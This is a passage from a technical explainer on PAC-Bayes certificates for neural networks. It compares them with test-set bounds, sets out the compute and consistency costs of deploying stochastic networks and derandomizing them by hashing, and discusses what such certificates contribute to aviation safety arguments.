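Foong and colleagues studied this case on synthetic tasks with one input variable and about 30 to 60 examples. They used meta-learning, in which a system practises on many generated tasks, to adapt the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the bound to make the bounds as low as possible. Under these favourable conditions, the PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound but looser than the binomial bound. They also note that Langford found test-set bounds tighter in 2005, on data sets of about 145 examples.

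Part of the reason is that, when the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is the Chernoff bound with an extra ln(2√n)/n on the right-hand side. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes proof can, on average, be tighter than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without this extra term. So when the posterior and prior are equal, the standard proof gives at best the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial bound.

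Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021). They compared two ways of using the same data on four classification tasks with between 3,751 and 11,183 records. In the first, they trained an ordinary network on 90% of the records and tested it on the other 10%. In the second, they trained a stochastic network on all the records and computed a PAC-Bayes certificate. Both guarantees had 96.5% confidence. The researchers repeated the experiment after randomly removing up to 98% of each data set to see the effect of sample size.

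On the full data sets, the PAC-Bayes certificates were competitive with the test-set bounds, especially the Chernoff version. When at least 75% of the data was removed, the certificates were clearly tighter. With the fewest records, 92 for Spambase and 75 for Bioresponse, the test-set bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% for Spambase and below 50% for Bioresponse.

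The test set's fixed 10% share of the data probably explains much of this advantage. A dataset of 92 records leaves only nine for testing, and even a perfect score on nine records limits the error only to 31%. The PAC-Bayes method used between 50% and 80% of the data for the prior, which left at least 20% for the certificate, twice the test set's share. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say the results may depend on the share held out, though they saw similar results at 20%.

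The certificate for the smallest version of Spambase is also surprisingly low. If 46 of the 92 records are used to compute the certificate, then even with zero divergence the PAC-Bayes-kl bound can fall below 20% only if the stochastic network errs on fewer than 3% of them. A test-set bound of 70% to 80% corresponds to roughly three or four errors among nine records. The two kinds of network had comparable test errors on average, so such a large difference in observed error rates would be odd. A tiny test set does give a poor guarantee, but these figures are weak evidence for how much PAC-Bayes can help.

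Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Foong and colleagues to the use of real data and a different way of learning the predictors. They also mention the computation their method requires. A stochastic network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one, its training objective takes more computation to evaluate, and the certificate requires sampling 150,000 networks. A test-set bound requires only one pass over the test examples.

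### Why a learned prior gives nearly the same answer

The tightest PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks all use data-dependent priors, centred on a network trained on part of the data. But the rest of the data is also a valid test set for that network.

In the running example, this network had a test error of 2.02%. Suppose it had the same error rate on the 30,000 images reserved for the certificate. With δ = 0.025, the binomial limit on its risk would be about 2.2% and the Chernoff limit 2.25%. If the posterior were identical to the prior and the weight noise caused no extra errors, the PAC-Bayes-kl limit would be 2.4%. The actual certificate of 2.79% is higher because it also accounts for the posterior's small move away from the prior and for estimating the Gibbs risk by sampling.

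In exchange, the posterior's mean has an error of 1.86% instead of 2.02%. The divergence per example is only 0.0010. Training the posterior changed almost nothing on the convolutional MNIST network, where the divergence per example is 0.0001 and the posterior's mean has an error of 1.05%, compared with 1.04% at the centre of the prior.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, made this comparison for fourteen certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published. For thirteen of them, stopping once the prior was trained and using the remaining data as a test set would have given a better guarantee. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call PAC-Bayes in such experiments "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

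Training can move the posterior further, but the certificate then gets worse. When the prior for the 9-layer network is trained on half of the CIFAR-10 data, the network at the centre of the prior has a test error of 25.18%.

| Objective | KL/n | Mean network's test error (%) | Certificate for stochastic network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_classic | 0.0035 | 24.37 | 29.01 |
| f_quad | 0.0089 | 24.39 | 30.34 |
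| f_lambda | 0.0611 | 22.25 | 37.30 |
| f_bbb | 1.5107 | 21.60 | 86.33 |

If the network at the centre of the prior had the same error rate on the 25,000 images reserved for the certificate, a test-set bound would limit its risk to about 25.7%, which is lower than all four certificates. With f_bbb, the second stage of training reduces the error by 3.6 percentage points, but the certificate is too loose to show this. A test-set bound on the final network would show the improvement, but it would require some labelled images that neither stage used.

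The two kinds of guarantee are not equivalent when the prior is random. The fully connected network at the centre of that prior misclassifies 88% of the digits, so testing it is pointless. The PAC-Bayes certificate of 31.55% is loose, but it uses only training data, and all of the improvement over the prior comes from training the posterior.

### What PAC-Bayes offers in return

The main practical argument for PAC-Bayes is that all the labelled data can contribute to training. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, practitioners typically reserve 10% to 35% of their data for testing. When labels are scarce, as with rare diseases, withholding that much can make the network substantially worse. On MNIST the effect is small. The network trained on half of the images had an error of 2.02%, compared with 1.52% for the ordinary network trained on 96% of them, so withholding 2% should raise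 the error by much less than half a percentage point. One can avoid even this increase by retraining on all the data after the test and applying the disagreement bound.

A second attraction is that the training objective can itself be a guarantee, as f_quad is, whereas ordinary training minimises only the loss on the sample. This helps limit overfitting. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained posteriors for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) without harming the test error or the certificate, but their priors, trained in the ordinary way, overfitted easily and needed dropout. A training method can therefore be useful even if one discards its certificate and certifies the resulting mean network with a test set.

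PAC-Bayes also allows a choice among many networks with little loosening of the bound, since the posterior can be chosen freely and a choice among C priors adds only ln(C)/n to the right-hand side. However, the union bound gives test sets a similar advantage. If the engineer tests C networks and deploys the best, replacing δ by δ/C keeps the guarantee valid. If the mean network in the running example had been the best of 1,000 candidates, its limit would rise from 2.1% to about 2.5%. With a million candidates, it would be about 2.7%, still below the PAC-Bayes certificate.

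This only works if the list of candidates is fixed before the test. In practice, people look at the results, change something and test again.

### What happens when people reuse a test set

Reusing test data to choose a classifier can make its measured error misleadingly low. Suppose 1,000 classifiers assign labels at random in a two-class task, so that each has a true error of 50%. On 10,000 test examples, their measured errors scatter around 50% with a standard error of half a percentage point, and the lowest is about 48.4%. With δ/1,000 in place of δ, the binomial limit on that classifier's true error is slightly above 50%, so the guarantee holds.

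Suppose someone uses the 1,000 results to build a new classifier by reversing the answers of every classifier that did worse than 50% and letting all 1,000 vote. Each voter is now right on about 50.4% of the test examples, and these small advantages add up, so the vote's measured error is about 40%. The binomial upper limit on its error is about 41% at 97.5% confidence, but its true error is still 50%. With 10,000 random classifiers, the measured error would fall to about 21%.

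The correction for 1,000 candidates does not cover the vote, because the vote was not one of them. The union bound would have to cover all 2^1000 votes that the procedure could have produced, one for each pattern of reversals. Real development is less extreme, but the same problem arises whenever test results influence the next design.

Strictly speaking, earlier use of the test set also affects the 2.1% limit for the mean network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the certificate, not the test error, to choose their settings, but researchers have used the MNIST test images for decades, and their results have influenced which architectures and training methods people now use. A company with its own data can avoid the problem by collecting a new test set and using it once, after making all design decisions.

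PAC-Bayes certificates have a similar weakness. If an engineer computes a certificate, changes how the prior is trained and tries again, the prior comes to depend on the certificate's data. The correction of ln(C)/n covers a list of C settings drawn up in advance, but not an open-ended search guided by earlier certificates.

### Whether PAC-Bayes explains generalization

A test can show that a network works on new data, but not why. PAC-Bayes is meant to explain why, since it derives a guarantee from the relation between the prior, the posterior and the training data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that it explains much.

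Most PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the posterior only through its average error on the sample and its divergence from the prior. Suppose a posterior's probability is redistributed in proportion to the prior among networks with the same error rate on the sample. The average error stays the same and the divergence cannot rise, so the bound cannot get worse. The best bound for a given prior therefore depends only on how much probability the prior gives to each sample error rate. The architecture and the structure of the data affect that bound only through these probabilities.

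A low bound therefore requires a prior that gives enough probability to good networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate how much is enough for Catoni's bound, a close relative of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. To certify an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples with 96.5% confidence, the prior must put a probability of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² on networks that err on less than 1.65% of the sample.

A prior that meets this requirement must already contain most of the solution. If a prior assigns every MNIST label independently at random, the probability of so few errors is below 10 to the power −50,000. If it already sorts the digits perfectly into ten groups and only matches the ten names to the groups at random, the probability of getting all the names right is one in 10!, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. If it sorts them into 20 groups and names each at random, the probability is about 1.9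 × 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small. Tighter bounds would require somewhat less of the prior, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge.

With a learned prior, this knowledge comes from ordinary training on the first part of the data. The certificate then confirms that the resulting network generalizes, but does not explain why training on 30,000 images should produce a network that works on others. In their words, PAC-Bayes "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight".

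In the CIFAR-10 results, the divergence often fell as networks got larger, which is puzzling because it is a sum over more weights. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggested that individual updates may be smaller in networks with more weights. Picard-Weibel and colleagues propose another explanation, that larger networks start from better priors and so gain less by moving away from them. But this assumes that larger networks generalize better, which is the fact that needed explaining.

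The objection is less convincing for priors that have not been trained. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds were loose, but they showed something a test set cannot, that ordinary training had found networks surrounded by a large region of networks that also perform well. Bounds based on compression similarly show that a network with a short description can perform well, though Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit that insight to compression, not PAC-Bayes. Neither finding strengthens the guarantee for a particular deployed network.

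### A bound for unmodified networks without a test set

Than and Phan claim to give a guarantee for an ordinary trained network using only its training data. They divide the input space into K regions and count how many training examples fall into each. For errors counted as 0 or 1, their bound is the training error plus a penalty that depends on these counts, K, the sample size and the chosen confidence level. The bound assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one source and that the regions are chosen without reference to the network or the training set.

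They computed the bound at 95% confidence for 30 networks trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, using 200 regions. One partition used random centres in the space of images, and the best one used centres computed from the separate ImageNet validation images. The table below shows four of their results, in percent. For comparison, the last column gives the binomial limit obtained by treating the test error as an error rate on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

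| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound, random partition | Bound, best partition | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 30.4 |
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1 | 23.9 | 49.8 | 39.6 | 24.2 |
| ConvNext Large | 3.8 | 15.6 | 40.5 | 30.3 | 15.9 |
| ViT-L/16 V1 | 3.5 | 20.3 | 40.1 | 30.0 | 20.6 |

The test-set bounds are much tighter, although they are not strictly valid because the validation images have been reused for years. A more serious problem is that the partition bound adds the same penalty for every network in the table (36.7 points with the random partition and 26.5 with the best one), so it ranks networks only by training error. The partition bound is lower for ViT-L/16 than for ConvNext Large, although ViT-L/16 makes almost a third more errors on new images.

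A penalty that does not depend on the network is the same whether or not the network has memorized its training data. Suppose a lookup table stores every training image with its label and gives a wrong label to every other image. Its training error is zero, so the bound limits its risk to between 26.5% and 36.7%, but it gets practically every new image wrong. The theorem explicitly allows the model to depend on the training data, so this counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Real networks can come close to this behaviour. Dziugaite and Roy cite experiments in which networks reached almost zero training error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with random labels.

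The error in the proof seems to be a step that holds the trained network fixed and then treats the training examples as fresh random draws, even though training fitted the network to them. This problem is separate from Bazinet and colleagues' objection to how Than and Phan choose the partition, and a better partition would not solve it.

If the examples were independent of the network, the step would be valid, but the result would be a very loose test-set bound. On 1.28 million independent test images, the binomial limit would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the measured error, whereas Than and Phan's bound adds at least 26.

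## Deploying the random network itself: cost and behaviour

An engineer who deploys the stochastic network itself does not need a disagreement count or a labelled test set, because the certificate already covers that network. However, the stochastic network requires more computation, and its answer to the same input can change from one request to the next.

### What one prediction costs

With 784 inputs, one per pixel, and 10 outputs, the running example's network has 784 × 600 + 600 × 600 + 600 × 10 = 836,400 weights, excluding biases. A fixed network stores one number per weight and uses each weight in one multiplication per image. The stochastic network stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight, which doubles the storage from about 3.3 to 6.7 megabytes at 32 bits per number.

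For every image, the stochastic network also draws a standard Gaussian number ε for each weight and computes w = μ + σε. It therefore needs about as many random numbers as multiplications. An ordinary processor takes several operations to produce one Gaussian number, so drawing the weights takes more computation than using them.

Drawing the weights adds proportionally less computation in convolutional networks. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. On a 32 × 32 image it uses each weight 1,024 times, so drawing the weights takes very little computation compared with the layer's 38 million multiplications.

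Processing images in batches speeds up a random network much less than a fixed one. A processor loads a fixed weight matrix from memory once and multiplies a whole batch by it. With fresh weights for every image, a batch of 250 needs 250 different matrices, or 209 million random numbers. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) notes that most methods with random weights avoid this extra work during training by using one draw of the weights for the whole batch.

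Taking a vote among 100 randomly drawn networks requires about 100 times as much computation as using one. An engineer could avoid drawing new networks for each prediction by storing 100 of them, which takes about 335 megabytes, but every image must still pass through all 100.

The certificate requires separate compute, but only once. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues sampled 150,000 networks and reserved 30,000 images for the certificate. If every network labels every image, that takes 4.5 billion passes, the same number as 4.5 billion predictions in service. These passes take less compute than those in service, though, because each network is drawn once for all 30,000 images instead of once per prediction.

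The large number of samples keeps the certificate tight. With 150,000 samples and a failure probability of 1%, a measured error of 2.04% gives an upper limit of 2.16% on the empirical Gibbs risk. With 1,000 samples, the same measured error would give a limit of just over 3.8%. Neither limit includes an allowance for the finite number of images.

### Shortcuts that keep the guarantee

The Gibbs risk depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn for each input, not on how the draws for different inputs are related. A batch of images can share one draw without changing the expected number of errors, because that number is the sum of the expected errors on each image, whether or not the draws are independent.

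Sharing one draw of the weights across a batch changes how errors cluster. Suppose that nine tenths of the posterior's networks err on 1% of inputs and one tenth err on 12%, so the Gibbs risk is 2.1%. With fresh weights for every image, a batch of 10,000 will contain about 210 errors. If each batch shares one draw, most batches will contain about 100 errors and one in ten will contain about 1,200. The certificate is equally valid in both cases, but an operator would find the second system much harder to manage. In the extreme case, the engineer keeps one draw permanently, and the certificate bounds only the average error over the networks that might have been drawn.

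Each draw must also come from the posterior regardless of the input. A system violates this condition if it draws ten networks and reports the most confident answer, or if it redraws whenever the first answer looks doubtful. Such a system may be more or less accurate than the stochastic network, but the certificate does not cover it.

A more economical method samples the sums that enter each unit instead of the weights. If a layer has inputs xᵢ and independent Gaussian weights with means μᵢⱼ and standard deviations σᵢⱼ, the sum entering unit j is itself Gaussian, with

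mean Σᵢ xᵢ μᵢⱼ and variance Σᵢ xᵢ² σᵢⱼ².

The sums for different units are independent because they use different weights. Two matrix multiplications therefore give the means and variances for the whole batch, and each unit then needs only one random number per image. In the running example this takes 1,210 random numbers per image instead of 836,400. The same step works for the next layer because it has its own independent weights, so each image's label has exactly the distribution that the certificate assumes.

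The method is exact only for fully connected layers without weight sharing, as Wen and colleagues point out. Suppose a convolutional filter consists of a single random weight w, and two pixels both have the value 1. The filter's two outputs are both equal to w, but drawing them separately would make them differ almost always. The result is a different random network, whose risk may be higher or lower than the certified risk. The method also requires Gaussian weights. It is not exact for the Laplace posteriors that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried, because a sum of Laplace variables does not have a Laplace distribution.

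Flipout, the method that gives Wen and colleagues' paper its name, works for convolutions too. It requires that the noise in different weights be independent and symmetric around zero. Flipping the sign of such noise at random leaves its distribution unchanged. Flipout therefore draws one noise matrix Δ for the batch and gives image n its own version by flipping signs,

Wₙ = W̄ + Δ ∘ (rₙsₙᵀ),

where W̄ holds the mean weights, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and rₙ and sₙ are random vectors of +1s and −1s. Each image meets weights with the right distribution, and the batch needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of one. Wen and colleagues designed this for training, where it makes the gradients less noisy, but the argument about distributions holds just as well in service.

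For a batch of 250 images in the running example, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Random numbers for the batch | Right distribution for each image? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for each image | 209 million | always |
| One draw for the batch | 836,400 | always, but errors bunch |
| Sampling the sums | 302,500 | only for fully connected layers with independent Gaussian weights |
| Flipout | 836,400, plus 798,500 random signs | if the noise is independent and symmetric |

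Flipout saves nothing when images arrive one at a time, since it still needs a full noise matrix. The draws within a batch are not fully independent, because all the images share the same noise magnitudes and differ only in the signs. This dependence does not affect the Gibbs risk, but it matters when an engineer measures disagreements or errors and applies the binomial limit, which assumes independent trials.

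### Latency and energy on real hardware

Measurements come mostly from work on Bayesian neural networks, which usually average many draws. Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, timed three networks on the ARM processors found in small devices. These are their times on a Cortex-A72 for one image, in milliseconds:

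| Network | Fixed weights, optimised code | 30 weight draws | One analytic pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.094 | 598 | 0.152 |
| LeNet-5 (small convolutional network) | 0.242 | 744 | 1.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 35 | 29,075 | 763 |

Thirty draws take between 800 and 6,400 times as long as one pass, rather than the expected 30 times or so. Much of the excess on the smallest network is probably software overhead, because the sampled version ran in Pyro, a general library for probabilistic models, while Klein and colleagues compiled and tuned the fixed version for the processor.

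With ResNet-18, thirty draws took 29 seconds for a batch of one image, 42 for ten and 155 for a hundred. A time per draw of about 0.93 seconds, plus 0.04 seconds for each image, fits all three figures to within 4%. If each draw served the whole batch, as this pattern suggests, preparing the random weights took more than 20 times as long as running an image through them. A stochastic network that drew fresh weights for every image would take nearly a second per image on this processor, against 0.035 seconds for the fixed network. This difference is far more than the factor of two that doubling the parameters might suggest, though better code would reduce it.

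The last column of the table gives times for Klein and colleagues' method. Like the method of Wieczorek and colleagues, it replaces sampling with a single analytic pass, and it assumes that the values inside the network are Gaussian. It is much faster than sampling and always gives the same answer for a given input. However, it only approximates the average over the posterior, and Klein and colleagues suspect that the approximation becomes too crude on harder data. Because the method produces another fixed predictor, a certificate for it would need its own disagreement bound or test set.

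Graphics processors make sampling much faster. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, ran a ResNet-18 with random weights on an NVIDIA A100 to classify CIFAR-100 images. Thirty draws took 0.125 seconds per image and 200 draws took 0.813 seconds, or about 4 milliseconds per draw in both cases. One draw per request would be practical for many uses, but averaging hundreds would not.

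Their method reduces the number of draws by stopping early on easy images. After each draw, it updates an interval for the average probability of each class. The intervals form a confidence sequence, so there is a 95% probability that all of them are correct at every stage of sampling. An ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if it is checked repeatedly and used to decide when to stop. Sampling ends when the lower limit for the leading class is above the upper limit for every other class, or after 200 draws.

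On 1,000 test images, the method used 48.6 draws on average and took 0.253 seconds per image, including 0.055 seconds to compute the intervals. It reached a decision on 89.9% of the images, and all of those decisions agreed with an average of 1,000 draws. Across all images, agreement was 99.8%. Using the same number of draws for every image required 136 draws per image to match this, and using 30 gave 98.4% agreement.

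Denoodt and Hess average probabilities, but their rule should also work for a majority vote, since a single vote is a list of probabilities in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The rule could then support the factor-two certificate of 5.58% in the running example, if the allowed chance of naming the wrong winner is added to that limit. Allowing a 5% chance per image would nearly double the limit, while allowing 0.1% would barely raise it but would leave more images undecided. The system would have to refuse those images or pass them to a person.

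Energy can matter more than time in a device that runs on a battery. In *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG*, Enciso, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that a conventional digital chip uses about 6.2 times as much energy per 8-bit operation when it generates and stores a random value for each weight. Each pass uses this extra energy, so a vote of 100 draws would use about 620 times as much energy as one pass of the fixed network. They say such overheads have kept Bayesian networks out of most commercial battery-powered products.

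Specialised chips can generate random numbers using very little energy. The circuit that Enciso and colleagues designed for search-and-rescue drones uses 640 attojoules (640 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules) per random number, so the 836,400 numbers for one image in the running example would take about half a nanojoule. *A 65 nm Multi-Modal Bayesian Inference Engine with 16.3 fJ/Sample Calibration-Free GRNG* (2026), which describes a chip for screening skin lesions at home, reports about 25 times as much energy per number, which would come to about 14 nanojoules per image. Neither total includes the energy for reading and multiplying the weights.

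*Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) measures the energy used by whole passes through a network. A small network used 0.89 millijoules per pass on a programmable chip and 360 millijoules on a GeForce RTX 3090 Ti graphics card. A larger one used 5.64 and 625 millijoules. These networks switch units off at random instead of adding Gaussian noise to the weights, so a certificate for them would have to use the distribution over which units are switched off.

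Efficient random number generators may also sample from the wrong distribution. The circuit of Enciso and colleagues adds the currents from eight of sixteen tiny transistors, chosen afresh each time. The sums look roughly Gaussian but fail two standard tests of normality. All the generators in one block of the chip also share the same choice of transistors, and only 12,870 choices are possible. Apart from electrical noise, the weights in that block can therefore take at most 12,870 joint settings, whereas the certificate assumes independent noise in every weight.

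Enciso and colleagues reply that Bayesian networks tolerate imperfect distributions. That may well be true of their accuracy, but it does not make a certificate for the Gaussian posterior valid on the chip. Small discrepancies in individual weights could add up across all 836,400, and theory gives no useful limit on the total effect. Running the chip on a labelled test set would settle the question, but the guarantee would then come from the test set.

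### When the same input gets two answers

The certificate also limits how often the stochastic network gives different answers to the same input. When two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the probability that two independent answers to a new input differ is at most twice the Gibbs risk, or 5.58% in the running example.

These contradictions occur on inputs where networks drawn from the posterior disagree. If 60% of the networks classify a digit as a 4 and 40% classify it as a 9, two independently drawn networks give different answers 48% of the time. In medicine, such inputs are the borderline cases, where patients are most likely to ask for a second reading. Besides the loss of trust when a diagnosis changes, Leblanc and Germain mention that randomness can obscure how a system reaches its predictions, making them harder to check for fairness.

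Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, list further practical complaints about random classifiers. They are hard to debug, test and visualise, they complicate production systems, and some practitioners object to them on ethical grounds. Anyone who can repeat a request can exploit the randomness. If a spam filter stops each copy of a message with probability 99%, a spammer who sends 300 copies has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

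The certificate does not cover this kind of attack, because it applies to one answer per new input and the spammer can try many times to get one favourable answer. If a share e of the networks err on an input, the chance of at least one error in k attempts is 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows for any e above zero.

Storing the first answer to every input would ensure that exact repeats of an input get the same answer. Cotter and colleagues analyse a method that achieves the same consistency without storing any answers.

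### Letting the input choose the draw

A hash function turns an input of any size into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. With a Gaussian posterior, a simple scheme would use the hash of the image as the starting value for the random number generator that draws the weights. The network would then always use the same weights for the same image, and so give it the same label, but would use different weights for almost any other image.

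Cotter and colleagues study classifiers with two labels, for which f(x) is the probability that the random classifier answers "yes" to x. They choose a hash function h at random from a suitable family, once and for all. It sends each input to one of k buckets, numbered 1 to k, and the new classifier answers "yes" when

f(x) ≥ (2h(x) − 1)/(2k).

With 100 buckets, an input with f(x) = 0.7 gets a "yes" in 70 of them. The answer for that input never changes, but among many different inputs with f(x) = 0.7, about 70% get a "yes". The family must be pairwise independent, meaning that one input's bucket carries no information about any other input's bucket.

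One can work out what happens to the certificate. Before anyone chooses the hash function, the probability that the new classifier errs on a given input equals the share e of networks that err on it. Its expected risk is therefore exactly the Gibbs risk L(Q). Its actual risk depends on the hash function, but the deviations on different inputs mostly cancel out. If no single input has a probability above p, the variance of the risk is at most p·L(Q), and Chebyshev's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of hash function,

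risk of the hashed classifier ≤ L(Q) + √(p·L(Q)/δ).

If no image makes up more than one in a million of the inputs and δ = 1%, the 2.79% certificate rises by only 0.17 points, to 2.96%, and the confidence falls from 96.5% to 95.5%. So the hashed network is a fixed predictor with almost the same certificate as the random network, which theory does not give for the mean network. However, it takes as much computation to run as the random network and has that network's somewhat higher error.

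The theorem of Cotter and colleagues has the same form but covers several rates at once, such as the false positive rates for different groups of people. They also prove that common inputs limit how closely any deterministic classifier can match the random one. Suppose that one tenth of all applicants submit identical applications and that the random classifier accepts 70% of them. A deterministic classifier must accept all of them or none, so some measured rate can change by at least three percentage points (0.1 × 0.3), whichever deterministic classifier one picks.

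Taking the majority answer can change such rates far more. If the random classifier outputs "yes" with probability 0.51 on every input, the majority answer is always "yes", although the classifier outputs "no" 49% of the time. Cotter and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets, using small collections of linear models trained to treat groups equally. On a data set of law students, the majority rule changed the true positive rate, summed over four settings, by 0.099 on test data, while hashing changed it by 0.001. The majority answer is often the better choice if only the error rate matters, but it can upset a balance between groups that depended on the randomness.

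The main weakness of hashing is that it can treat similar inputs differently. Changing one pixel produces a different hash and a different set of weights. If a tenth of the networks err on an image, roughly one in ten barely altered copies will get the wrong label. A spammer who gets the same result each time he resends a message can add a space and try again. Two nearly identical loan applicants may receive opposite answers, which conflicts with the principle that similar people should be treated alike.

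To reduce this problem, one can group similar inputs into clusters and hash the cluster instead of the input, so that every input in a cluster gets the same weights. But p in the bound then becomes the probability of the largest cluster. With 10,000 equally likely clusters, the 2.79% certificate rises by 1.7 points, to about 4.5%. With 25 clusters, it rises by more than 33 points. Someone must also decide which inputs count as similar, and two similar inputs can still fall into different clusters.

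*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) uses locality-sensitive hashing to soften the boundaries. The probability that two inputs land in different buckets equals their distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so two inputs at distance 0.01 would share a bucket under 99% of the possible hash functions. A second, pairwise independent hash then assigns a random-looking number to each bucket. Nearly identical inputs are therefore likely to be treated the same, although any particular hash function will still separate some of them.

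### Robots that run a random policy

Some robotics researchers have run the randomized predictor itself. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2021) treat each environment, such as a room with obstacles, as one data point. A control policy, which turns sensor readings into movements, takes the place of the classifier, and a cost for outcomes such as collisions takes the place of the classification error. The certificate bounds the expected cost in a new environment when the robot draws its policy from the posterior. Their examples include obstacle avoidance and grasping in simulation, and flying a small drone through real obstacle courses.

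Many of the drawbacks of random networks are milder for the robot because it draws one policy at the start of a run and keeps it until the end. It needs only one draw per run, and its policy does not change partway through. It also rarely meets exactly the same environment twice, so it has few chances to behave differently in the same one. Drawing a new policy for every sensor reading would produce a different system, which the certificate would not cover.

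The usual substitutes for the random network can be dangerous for a robot. If half the policies pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, averaging their steering commands sends the robot straight into the obstacle.

In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) simplify the draw as well. They first train a policy network on expert demonstrations, with an additional random input that selects among different ways of doing the task. The posterior is a distribution over this input, not over all the network's weights, so choosing a policy takes only a few random numbers. They computed certificates for grasping mugs, pushing objects and navigating indoors, and tested the first two tasks both in simulation and on a real robot arm.

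Hardware trials can show that a certificate is badly wrong, but confirming a good one takes many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds more than 90% of the time requires 29 successes in a row, and more trials if any fail. A certificate computed in simulation covers real environments only if the simulator reproduces their variety and the robot's physics. Success on hardware is therefore evidence that the simulator is good enough, as well as evidence about the policy.

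### Noise on the input instead of the weights

Randomized smoothing is a better-known method that also uses randomness in service, but for a different guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, keep the network's weights fixed and add Gaussian noise to the image. The smoothed classifier gives the label that the network outputs most often over all such noisy copies. If that label has probability at least p, with p above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

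σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. The guarantee concerns one image at a time and makes no assumption about where images come from, but it does not say whether the label is right.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a failure probability of 0.1%. Even if all the copies get the same label, the certified distance is only about 3.8σ, and with 1,000 copies it would be about 2.5σ. Certifying 10,000 images takes a billion passes, whereas a PAC-Bayes certificate needs no further computation after deployment. But each pass takes less computation than a pass with random weights, because noise on an MNIST image takes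 784 random numbers instead of 836,400, and all the copies share one weight matrix.

The smoothing guarantee covers a fixed function, the vote over all possible noise, so a system that uses smoothing must take enough samples to identify the winning label. In Cohen and colleagues' method, the system declines to answer when the two leading labels are too close to separate. The PAC-Bayes certificate covers a single random draw, so a stochastic network needs only one pass per input, but it has no similar way to detect a doubtful input.

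## What a safety argument can claim

A certificate limits an error rate, but a safety argument has to limit harm. Consider a network that looks for other aircraft in images from a camera on a small plane. Suppose its stochastic version has a certificate of 2.79%, as in the running example, and its makers want to claim that it will endanger the plane on at most 2.79% of images. They need five premises:

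- The network on the plane is the certified one, or provably close to it.
- Future images come from the same distribution as the images behind the certificate.
- The loss that the certificate limits measures the harm.
- What matters is the average over images, not the result on any particular kind of image.
- A limit of 2.79% is low enough.

The PAC-Bayes theorem proves none of these premises. It assumes the one about future images, and the others depend on what people deploy and what they use it for.

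### Matching the deployed network to the certified one

In the running example, the possible ways of getting from a certificate to a deployed predictor support these claims:

| Deployed predictor | Link to a guarantee | Limit on its error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | none (bare substitution) | none | none |
| Vote | factor-two proof | 5.58% | 96.5% |
| Mean network | disagreement count (illustrative) | about 3.8% | 95.5% |
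| Mean network | labelled test set | about 2.1% | 97.5% |
| Stochastic network | none needed | 2.79% | 96.5% |

If the mean network is simply substituted for the randomized one, the premise is false and nothing replaces it. The published measurements are reassuring, since all 56 mean networks had test errors below their certificates. But even if we treat the 56 as a random sample of such networks, which is generous because many of them share data and architectures, this result shows with 97.5% confidence only that fewer than 6.4% of mean networks have test errors above their certificates. This evidence from similar networks may belong in a safety argument, but the certificate's 96.5% confidence does not apply to it.

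The other links differ in what an assessor has to check. The factor-two proof requires no additional checks. With a disagreement count, the labelled images used for the certificate and the unlabelled images used for the count must both represent the images the plane will encounter. With a test-set bound, the test images must not have been used in development. If the stochastic network itself is deployed, the hardware must draw the weights from the right distribution.

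### How EASA verifies a network twice

Even a fixed network usually changes between testing and use. Engineers train it on one kind of computer and then convert it, often to lower numerical precision, to run on another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the version that runs on the aircraft.

EASA sets out what it expects in Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024), which covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The paper is not a binding rule, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. Its objective on generalization, LM-04, reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Several other objectives are linked to it:

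| Objective | Model | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
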